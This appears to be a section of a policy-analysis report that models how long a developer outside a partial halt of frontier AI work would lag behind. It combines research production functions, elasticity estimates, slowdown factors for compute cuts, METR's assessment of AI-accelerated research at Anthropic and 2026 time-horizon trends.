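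Frontier training runs are far larger than 10^16 FLOP, so that rate doesn't carry over directly to a serious outsider. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. At that rate, an outsider with frozen compute needs 4.9 years to close a tenfold gap and 7.2 years to close a thirtyfold one, more than twice as long as in the reference case. If its compute still grew fivefold a year, closing the tenfold gap would take 1.1 years instead of 0.85. The assumption about algorithmic progress therefore matters most if a halt also stops the flow of chips.

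Some models imply even slower progress for an outsider. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while the developer has enough training compute to exploit them, so an outsider with frozen compute eventually stops progressing. In the law of progress that Whitfill and colleagues use, the growth rate of algorithms eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so it falls toward zero if compute stops growing. They also sketch a version with human researchers. If the outsider's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, their figures imply long-run algorithmic progress of about 1.35 times a year on frozen compute, with faster progress at first because the slowdown is gradual.

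Better data may reduce the effect. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. The experiments on Transformers and LSTMs did not test data. A shortage of compute might also push the outsider toward methods that suit small training runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests already happens in academic labs. DeepSeek, with far fewer chips than the American leaders, developed some well-known ways to save compute. But Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, and it expects labs with little compute to innovate more slowly, if anything.

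When the leader stops, the outsider also loses a source of ideas, because there may be no new frontier innovations to learn from. The threefold rate is an average for a field in which methods spread, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that progress for developers with less compute could slow substantially if frontier companies keep their innovations secret.

For a given k, the formula is therefore better read as a low estimate of the delay. It assumes that the outsider has the leader's algorithms from the first day and progresses at the frontier's pre-halt rate from then on. If either assumption is too generous, the outsider will take longer. The delay could still be shorter than the estimate if the outsider pools more chips or its AI systems begin to speed up its research.

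## How research speed depends on compute, talent and algorithms

The lag formula takes the outsider's rate of algorithmic progress as given. A research production function calculates that rate from two inputs, the outsider's research labor and its compute for experiments.

### The production function

Let A be the efficiency multiplier from better algorithms, as before, with W for researchers' labor and E for research compute. A common form, which adds labor to the law that Whitfill and colleagues use, is

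growth rate of A = c × W^α × E^ε / A^β.

The constant c fits the equation to a lab's past progress, and the exponents α and ε set how much each input matters. As in their law, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.7, once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same staff and chips improve them at 62 percent of the earlier rate.

Steady progress therefore needs growing inputs. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimates that compute grows threefold a year and that ε is about 0.45. Compute alone then raises the research input about 1.6-fold a year. If staff also grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, and α is 0.55, the total input grows about 2.1-fold a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year with those inputs, β is about 0.7.

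Under this law, a lab whose staff and chips stopped growing would improve its algorithms 2.3-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. In the lag model, the outsider with frozen compute kept improving its algorithms threefold every year, so the model's catch-up time of 2.1 years is too short if the law is right.

### Research elasticity

The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which research speed changes when research compute changes by one percent. With labor and current algorithms held fixed, an outsider with 1/k of the leader's research compute works at k^(−ε) of the leader's speed. An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore work at 32 percent of the leader's speed if ε is 0.5, 56 percent if ε is 0.25, and 10 percent if ε is 1.

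These percentages apply to the logarithm of efficiency, so threefold progress a year at 32 percent speed becomes 3^0.32, or about 1.4-fold a year. They cover only the search for better methods. The lag model accounts separately for the outsider's smaller final training runs.

Most modelers put ε near 0.5, the value Gan's model uses. Kwa's 0.45 comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who suggests that research speed is roughly labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives labor and compute similar weight. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are judgments about how research works, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modeling.

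Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers four times faster would make AI progress 1.75 times faster. Greenblatt's exponent would give 4^0.55, or 2.1. The two figures are consistent if about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest comes from growing training compute, which faster researchers don't affect.

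A constant ε may also be inaccurate for a large cut in compute. An outsider with a tenth of the compute can run a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a tenth of the size. Running smaller experiments slows research little if they identify the right ideas, but they can understate an idea's value. For instance, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about a quarter as large in runs 30 times smaller.

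At that rate, an idea's measured advantage shrinks by a factor of 2.6 when the experiment is ten times smaller. A lab would still notice a 26-fold improvement, because it would show up as a tenfold one. A twofold improvement at full size would look worse than the existing method, and the lab would probably drop it. Most improvements are much smaller than the Transformer, so if their advantages also grow with scale, a lab restricted to small experiments would miss many of them. It is unclear how common this problem is, because the Transformer experiments compared only a few designs.

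More efficient algorithms can partly make up for limited compute. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithmic improvements have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. An outsider that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same compute. It gains less if experiments have to grow along with the best models to remain useful.

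### Adding talent

Suppose the outsider has 10 percent of the leader's research compute and half its talent. The outsider's research speed then depends on whether researchers can make up for the missing chips.

The Cobb-Douglas form used above gives each input a fixed exponent, so compute and talent can partly substitute for each other. With exponents of one half, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute and half its talent works at (0.1 × 0.5)^0.5, or 22 percent, of the leader's speed. Threefold yearly progress would fall to about 1.3-fold. If the inputs can't substitute at all, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and the scarcer input sets the speed. The outsider then works at 10 percent of the leader's speed, and most of its researchers lack the compute to run experiments.

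A more general form, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), covers both cases:

speed = (½ W^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

W and E are now fractions of the leader's labor and compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher when labor and compute can more easily replace each other. It is zero when they must be used in fixed proportions and one for a Cobb-Douglas function.

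| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Speed with half the talent | Speed with equal talent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 17 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 22 percent | 32 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent | 43 percent |
| Unlimited | 30 percent | 55 percent |

The right-hand column shows what the outsider gains by recruiting until it matches the leader's staff. If σ is 0.5 or less, it gains almost nothing, and a halt that lets researchers leave for the outsider loses little of its effect. If σ is 2, the outsider's research speeds up by about two thirds, so controls on hiring would matter a good deal.

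The table assumes that the leader's staff and chips were in balance before the halt. Suppose instead that proportions are fixed and the leader's researchers could use only half its compute. The outsider, with a tenth of the leader's compute, would then work at 20 percent of the leader's speed. CES estimates have this weakness in general, because they depend on which input was scarce when the data were collected.

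Headcount may also overstate how much a smaller staff slows research. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 applies to making each researcher faster, not to adding researchers, and Cotra argues that ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. If the exponent on headcount were 0.3, halving the staff would reduce speed by only 19 percent, and the outsider in the Cobb-Douglas case would run at 26 percent instead of 22.

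Studies inside AI companies provide more evidence about how research tasks substitute for one another than about labor and compute. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this to estimate how much coding agents had sped up the average researcher. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

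Kwa then varied how well coding substitutes for other research work. If the two had to be done in fixed proportion, even infinitely fast coding could at most double code output, because the other tasks would limit it. An eightfold rise in code output therefore rules out fixed proportions. For elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2, the estimated speed-up stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

The main doubt is whether the extra code is worth as much as the old code. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI-assisted code could be 1.8 times as long for the same functionality, which would reduce the speed-up to about 2. None of this measures σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, and a researcher who codes faster may then wait longer for chips.

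### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research run on compute, so a developer with more compute can also have more research labor. If AI systems did all the work and both developers gave them the same fraction of their chips, an outsider with a tenth of the other developer's compute would also have a tenth of its labor. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the outsider's research speed would be (0.1 × 0.1)^0.5, or 10 percent of the other developer's. Full automation therefore raises ε, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute, from one half to one, and the outsider's human talent no longer affects its speed.

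A case in which humans and AI systems both supply research labor is closer to the present. If the leader's human researchers supply one unit of labor and its AI systems supply nine, an outsider with half the people and a tenth of the chips gets 0.5 units from its people and 0.9 from its AI systems. That is 14 percent of the leader's labor, and it gives the outsider 12 percent of the leader's research speed, compared with 22 percent if humans supplied all the labor. Doubling the outsider's human staff would raise its speed only to 14 percent.

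This calculation treats AI labor as a direct replacement for people. If AI systems instead multiply what each person can do, using few chips, the outsider keeps half the leader's labor and stays at 22 percent of the leader's speed. If its AI systems were worse, giving each person a threefold boost against the leader's tenfold, it would again have about 15 percent of the leader's labor and run at 12 percent of its speed.

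Automating research can widen the gap in relative speed between the leader and an outsider and still bring the outsider to a milestone sooner, if the outsider's AI systems are also good at research. In the mixed case, the leader had ten times the labor that its people alone could supply, which makes its research about three times as fast in the Cobb-Douglas form. The outsider works at 12 percent of that speed, or about 37 percent of the leader's unassisted pace.

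### Measured algorithmic progress

A modeler needs the frontier's own rate of algorithmic progress to turn a relative speed into a yearly rate. Early measurements came from image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run a system at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They convert this to a doubling of efficiency every 15 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Early estimates for language models were higher, at about threefold a year.

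The recent estimates above, from Gundlach's 1.6-fold a year to MIRI's 60-fold, differ largely because they measure different things. Gundlach's excludes gains from better training data, so it is probably too low for an outsider that can keep improving its data. MIRI's is probably too high for an outsider with nobody left to copy, because it covers developers who can copy those ahead of them.

Threefold and tenfold are both reasonable values for yearly progress, but they give quite different results. At 22 percent speed, threefold falls to 1.3-fold and tenfold to 1.7-fold.

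Frontier AI may also have started improving faster. Epoch AI compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with earlier models on four measures of capability. On three, the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast, after an initial jump. The fourth, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

These measures reflect capability, so they don't isolate the effect of algorithms. At about the same time, developers were spending more compute on each answer and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. An outsider short of chips could copy the method but couldn't use it as heavily.

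### Has AI already sped up research at the frontier?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

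METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

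The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

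AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. Those figures would help most in estimating ε.

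In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

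Doubling the rate of overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Part of the growth in capability comes from training compute, whose growth did not accelerate, so algorithms have to supply all of the increase. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms previously improved tenfold a year, algorithmic progress has to become 2.7 times as fast to double the total. If algorithms previously improved threefold a year, it has to become 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this speed-up and squares it, because labor is only half of the research input, to get a labor speed-up of four to nine.

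Even that isn't enough for long, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. With β = 0.7 and Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 3.5 times the usual labor at first, 7 times after six months and 14 times after a year. Cotra accounts for the same effect and estimates a factor of about 10 for Anthropic, close to the 12-fold speed-up that staff informally report.

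Self-reports can be unreliable. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Taken at face value, a 12-fold labor speed-up and algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast imply a labor exponent of about 0.4. The true exponent would be higher if staff exaggerate or if ideas have become harder to find. If the exponents of labor and compute add up to one, ε is then at most 0.6, and an outsider with equal talent and a tenth of the compute progresses at least 25 percent as fast. This only weakly supports the usual value of one half, but it uses data that the usual guesses don't.

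Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI had automated some components with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon scored above the index's trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

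The two results need not conflict. Both are based on how quickly a capability index rises, but they use different indexes and cover different periods and companies. One company may also have had better research agents or made more use of them. Google assessed itself, while METR was an outside evaluator, though most of its evidence isn't public.

Google DeepMind's position may also have changed since October. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His claim comes from an interview rather than a measurement, and AI can contribute a lot to research without making each year's progress larger than the last.

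Under a partial halt, faster progress at the frontier shortens the outsider's lag if the outsider speeds up too. At the growth rates in the reference case, a tenfold gap in effective compute corresponds to a lag of ten months. If both developers progress twice as fast, the lag falls to five months. An outsider with few chips to run AI systems that do research would get only part of that speed-up, so its lag would be longer than five months.

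### Feedback on a fixed stock of chips

An outsider that can't get more chips might still accelerate if its AI systems improve themselves. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, which can then find further improvements. Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. They conclude that if research were fully automated, this feedback could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

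Their comparison measures effort by headcount, so it attributes to researchers gains that growing compute helped produce. Including compute in the production function can reverse the result. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each gain in efficiency gives an equal gain in AI labor. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(0.55 − β). With β = 0.7, the exponent is negative, so each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 10 percent.

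Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on two assumptions. If better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need in the same proportion, the exponent becomes 1 − β, or 0.3, and each doubling speeds progress up by about 23 percent. The other assumption is the past rate of algorithmic progress, which is used to estimate β. If algorithms improved tenfold a year on the same inputs, rather than threefold, ideas were easier to find and β is only 0.33. Each doubling then speeds progress up by about 16 percent, even if experiments need as much compute as before.

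A developer outside the halt with fixed compute and fully automated research could either slow down or speed up. If its experiments need as much compute as before, the dividing line is a past rate of about fourfold a year. Current estimates fall on both sides of that line, so the published evidence can't settle which would happen. Frontier research was not yet fully automated in October 2026, when METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

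## Models of a large cut in research compute

A large cut in research compute slows the search for better algorithms and shrinks the training runs that use them. A model of such a cut has to combine both effects and include an assumption about what happens to the progress the developer had already made.

In 2026, simulations used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model with a modified definition of effective compute. They gave a combined slowdown factor N of about 6 for a tenfold cut, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The simulated developer cuts its experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion.

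### Two ways to define effective compute

Forecasters usually multiply total training compute by the efficiency of current algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this approach in Epoch AI's GATE and the model from Davidson's compute-centric report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Cotra applies the same calculation to Anthropic's progress, and the lag formula also uses it.

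The product works well while compute grows quickly and smoothly, because most of the total compute used is then recent. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the past year accounts for 80 percent of all the training compute the developer has ever used. After a sudden cut, most of the total comes from before the cut, and the product becomes inaccurate.

Suppose a developer has spent 100 units of compute on training, using methods with an efficiency of 1, so its best model has 100 units of effective compute. A cut leaves it with 10 units a year for training. Over the next year its methods become twice as efficient.

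One way to model the cut using the product is to divide the total by ten, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 units after a year. This overestimates the slowdown because it treats the developer as having lost most of its capability, when it still has its best model and can train it further and use it for research.

The other way is to add the new spending to the old total, which gives 110 × 2 = 220 units. The developer's effective compute more than doubles on 10 units of new training, because this method applies this year's discoveries to training runs that ended years ago. It therefore underestimates the slowdown. Algorithms account for most of the growth in effective compute, so by this method even a tenfold cut would slow progress by only about half.

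The modified model applies each improvement only to compute the developer spends afterwards. In the example, 10 new units at an average efficiency of about 1.5 add 15 to the developer's existing 100, for a total of 115.

This model treats AI progress as one continuous training run, but developers sometimes start over, for instance to adopt a new architecture. A smaller developer with 10 units a year at an efficiency of 2 would then need five years to get back to 100. A real cut might therefore slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates. However, some improvements, such as better tools for an AI agent, raise the capability of an existing model with little or no retraining, which would reduce the slowdown.

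### Deriving the slowdown factor

Let M be the effective compute in the best model, F the training compute spent per year, and A the efficiency of current algorithms. Each year's training adds A × F to M, so

growth rate of M = A × F / M.

A cut that divides F by k also divides this growth rate by k, because the cut doesn't immediately change A or M. The growth rate then recovers because algorithms keep improving, so each new unit of training adds more relative to M, until effective compute grows about as fast as algorithms improve.

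Algorithms follow the law from the previous section,

growth rate of A = R / A^β,

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The cut divides R by a factor r, which is smaller than k if research depends on anything besides compute.

One can reconstruct the slowdown factor from these two equations by comparing a developer with the cut to one without it when each reaches the same M.

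1. The smaller developer has k times less training compute and progresses N times more slowly. For the first equation to hold for both, its algorithms must be k / N times as efficient as the larger developer's.
2. Because its algorithms are further along, its next improvement is harder to find by a factor of (k / N)^β. It also has r times less research effort, so its algorithms improve r × (k / N)^β times more slowly.
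3. Once growth has settled, M and A grow at the same rate, so this factor must equal N. Solving N = r × (k / N)^β gives

N = (r × k^β)^(1/(1+β)).

With k = 10 and N = 6, the smaller developer needs algorithms 1.7 times as efficient to reach the same capability. The result doesn't depend on M, so the slowdown is the same at every level of capability.

The formula gives sensible answers at both extremes. If β is very large, improvements are almost impossible to find, so the developer can't make up for lost training compute with better algorithms, and N approaches k. If β is near zero, having better algorithms doesn't make the next improvement any harder. Smaller training runs then set the developer back once in algorithms but don't slow it down permanently, and N approaches r.

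If research effort has a constant elasticity ε with respect to compute, r equals k^ε and the formula becomes

N = k^((ε + β)/(1 + β)).

With ε = 0.5 and β = 0.7, N is 5.1. Gan's square-root rule gave about 3.2 for the same cut, because it has no separate term for smaller training runs. If ε = 1, as when AI systems do all the research on the developer's own chips, N is 10 for any β.

The simulated median of N = 6 at k = 10 implies that N is about k^0.78. For β = 0.7, that requires an ε of about 0.62, somewhat above the usual guess of one half. A higher value makes sense for the later stages of AI development, when AI systems supply most of the labor and experimental compute becomes the main constraint. In the simulations, N ranged from 5.2 to about 6 depending on the capability level at which the cut happened, which is roughly consistent with the derivation's claim that the level doesn't matter.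 The median was about 5 for a cut two years before the Automated Coder milestone (AI that fully automates coding).

The next table extends the result to other values of k. The first, second and last rows use the estimates for China.

| Reduction factor, k | N at the low end | Median N | N at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (two thirds of China's chips in one program) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5.6 (one fifth) | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
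| 10 (reference case) | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 17 (one fifteenth) | 4.7 | 9.1 | 13 |

Only the row for k = 10 comes from simulations. The other rows assume that the same exponent holds for smaller and larger cuts, but the elasticity of research effort may well vary over so wide a range. Errors in k matter more for N than for the lag. Raising k from 5.6 to 17 adds about five months to the lag when growth rates match the leader's, but more than doubles N.

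### A baseline with frozen inputs

The simulations compare two developers whose inputs are frozen when they reach a first milestone. One keeps the compute and labor it had at that point, while the other has its compute cut tenfold before the freeze. An ordinary forecast assumes that chips and staff keep growing, so it describes a developer faster than either. It is therefore a mistake to multiply an ordinary forecast of two years by 6 and conclude that the developer with less compute would take twelve.

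The same equations show how much this matters. This example assumes that before the cut, training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year. It uses β = 0.7 and r = 4.2, which give a long-run N of 6, and leaves out AI labor.

| Gain in effective compute | Inputs keep growing | Inputs frozen | Compute cut tenfold, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 4 months | 2.7 years |
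| 10-fold | 10 months | 1.6 years | 11.5 years |
| 100-fold | 1.7 years | 6.1 years | 39 years |

With the cut, a tenfold gain takes about 7 times as long as in the frozen baseline and about 14 times as long as in the ordinary forecast. The slowdown relative to the frozen baseline starts near a factor of 10 and falls toward 6 as the growth rate recovers, so a milestone just beyond the frontier is delayed proportionally more than a distant one.

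The table gives too many years for a developer whose AI systems do much of its research, because those systems would improve along with its models. The simulations include this AI labor. The gap between the first two columns also narrows if the remaining progress takes only a few months, since nobody's stock of chips grows much in that time.

The general formula for delay adds (N − 1) times the time the leader still needed to the outsider's catch-up time. It assumes that the leader's inputs would have been frozen too. If T is the ordinary forecast of the leader's remaining time and B is the time it would have needed with frozen inputs, the correct version is

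delay = catch-up time + N × B − T.

For the tenfold gain in the table, T is 0.85 years and B is 1.6 years. With N = 7.1, the outsider arrives 10.7 years late, not counting catch-up time. The simpler formula gives 5.2 years, about half as much. If the outsider can keep adding chips, the true delay is shorter than either figure, because N applies to an outsider whose compute stays at a tenth of the leader's last level.

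A catch-up term is still necessary because the developer in the simulations starts with the frontier's best model and algorithms. That starting point fits a company that suddenly loses most of its chips, or a covert project that has copied the leader's model. An outsider that was behind when the halt began has to reach the frontier first.

### Task length in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from a less drastic change, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. They first observe that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate over nearly the same years. The compute series is partly guesswork, because they converted the spending in OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data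 into FLOP by assuming which chips the company used, at what price and how intensively.

The three-step derivation uses the usual definition of effective compute, A × C, which causes less trouble here because compute never drops suddenly.

1. Time horizon depends only on effective compute. If one percent more effective compute lengthens it by γ percent, the growth rate of time horizon is γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms.
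2. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is compute for experiments. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. At recent growth rates, the adjustment takes only months.
3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total.

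Together these give

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

Since both growth rates were constant from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

Under this law, an outsider to a partial halt whose compute is always a tenth of the leader's follows the leader's path with a delay equal to the time compute takes to grow tenfold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth of frontier training compute at a factor of 4.8 a year, which makes the lag about 18 months. The lag formula gave ten months for the same gap because it assumes the outsider starts with the leader's algorithms, whereas here the outsider has to find its own with a tenth of the experiments.

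The law is less useful when an outsider's compute is frozen, because the delay then depends on how fast the outsider progresses before its growth fades.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log training compute, and models built with other methods should fall on a parallel line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores.

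They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which is an inefficient use of compute for the largest ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

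The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute lets a model complete tasks 2.8 times as long. That is one and a half doublings, or about ten months of progress at the old pace, which matches the lag formula's result for a tenfold gap in effective compute. The slope also implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The test covers only two model families, and the researchers do not treat its result as decisive. A curve that flattens slightly fits better than a straight line, explaining 97.2 percent of the variation. The test also compares models with the same algorithms, so it provides no evidence on how experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the part of the theory that matters most for a partial halt.

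### A seven-year delay for month-long tasks

Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast by multiplying the past ratio of the two growth rates by a projection of future compute. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, held growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. The slowdown in compute growth after about 2028 produces the delays given earlier for month-long tasks: four years at 50 percent reliability and seven at 80 percent.

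Including human labor in the model changes the result little. With labor given two thirds of the weight in research, and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Staff grow so much more slowly than compute that they contribute only a small part of total growth, even with the larger weight. The researchers add that a fall in investment would probably slow hiring as well.

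Neither version includes AI systems that do research, and the paper states that its forecasts hold only until AI research begins to speed up progress without more chips. Epoch AI thinks such a software-only acceleration is less likely if it takes a lot of compute to demonstrate the value of the most important algorithmic advances, which is close to what Whitfill and colleagues assume. The AI Futures Project's model does include AI labor, so it can represent the acceleration, and N then compares two developers that both benefit from it.

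### What the 2026 time horizon data show

If the proportional law is right, time horizons can grow faster only when compute does. In January, METR (2026) published new time-horizon estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170, including more than twice as many that take a person eight hours or longer. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, but growth was much faster toward the end of the period. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on a new, harder set of tasks.

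The last column of the table shows the yearly compute growth needed to explain each doubling time, assuming that 4.8-fold growth corresponds to the long-run trend.

| Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth in time horizon | Yearly compute growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Since 2023 (January estimate) | 131 days | 7-fold | 11-fold |
| Since 2024 (January estimate) | 89 days | 17-fold | 32-fold |
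| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 17-fold |

Training compute grew much more slowly than that. Epoch AI's November figure was still about fivefold a year. Unless the measurements are badly off, the constant ratio that the proportional law needs did not hold beyond the data the law was based on.

Some of the change comes from measurement. Replacing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, because METR's estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By May, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

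Such errors affect the level of a time horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

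Even the older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so new tasks can't explain most of the acceleration. Individual releases also show faster progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* contains a forecast, made when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already a little above the old trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on the harder tasks, which probably understates the progress since then compared with the old set.

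### Why time horizons grew faster than compute

*METR Time Horizons* offers one explanation in which compute is still the main driver of progress. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which started as a small part of developers' training compute. Developers could therefore increase it much faster than total compute for a while, and it may have improved performance on long tasks more than the same compute spent on ordinary training. This boost has to end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the budget, and the essay expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In that case, the proportional law would fail for only a few years.

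The other explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research, which the model rules out. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this explanation for 2026, since it found a doubling in the pace of progress that faster growth in training compute did not explain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

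The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. Time horizons were already doubling every 89 days in data through about the end of 2025, before AI is likely to have contributed much to the acceleration at Anthropic, so reinforcement learning is the better explanation for that period. But in November 2026 growth was still nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend, when the boost from reinforcement learning should have been fading and AI was doing far more of the research. We can't separate the two causes with these data, but a year of growth near the old rate would favor the reinforcement learning explanation.

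Either way, the forecast delays need revision. Public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time. A working month is about 160 hours, so that task length must double roughly two and a half more times to reach a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would happen around August 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins, and the forecast four-year delay at 50 percent reliability would disappear.

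The seven-year delay at 80 percent reliability is harder to dismiss, especially if the milestone is real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task AI can complete, based on METR's data, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

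A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take a year and a half at the current pace and nearly three years at the earlier pace. Month-long tasks at that standard would probably arrive after 2028, when compute is scarcer. The delay from that scarcity would depend on how much of the research AI systems can do with the chips available, which the proportional law leaves out.

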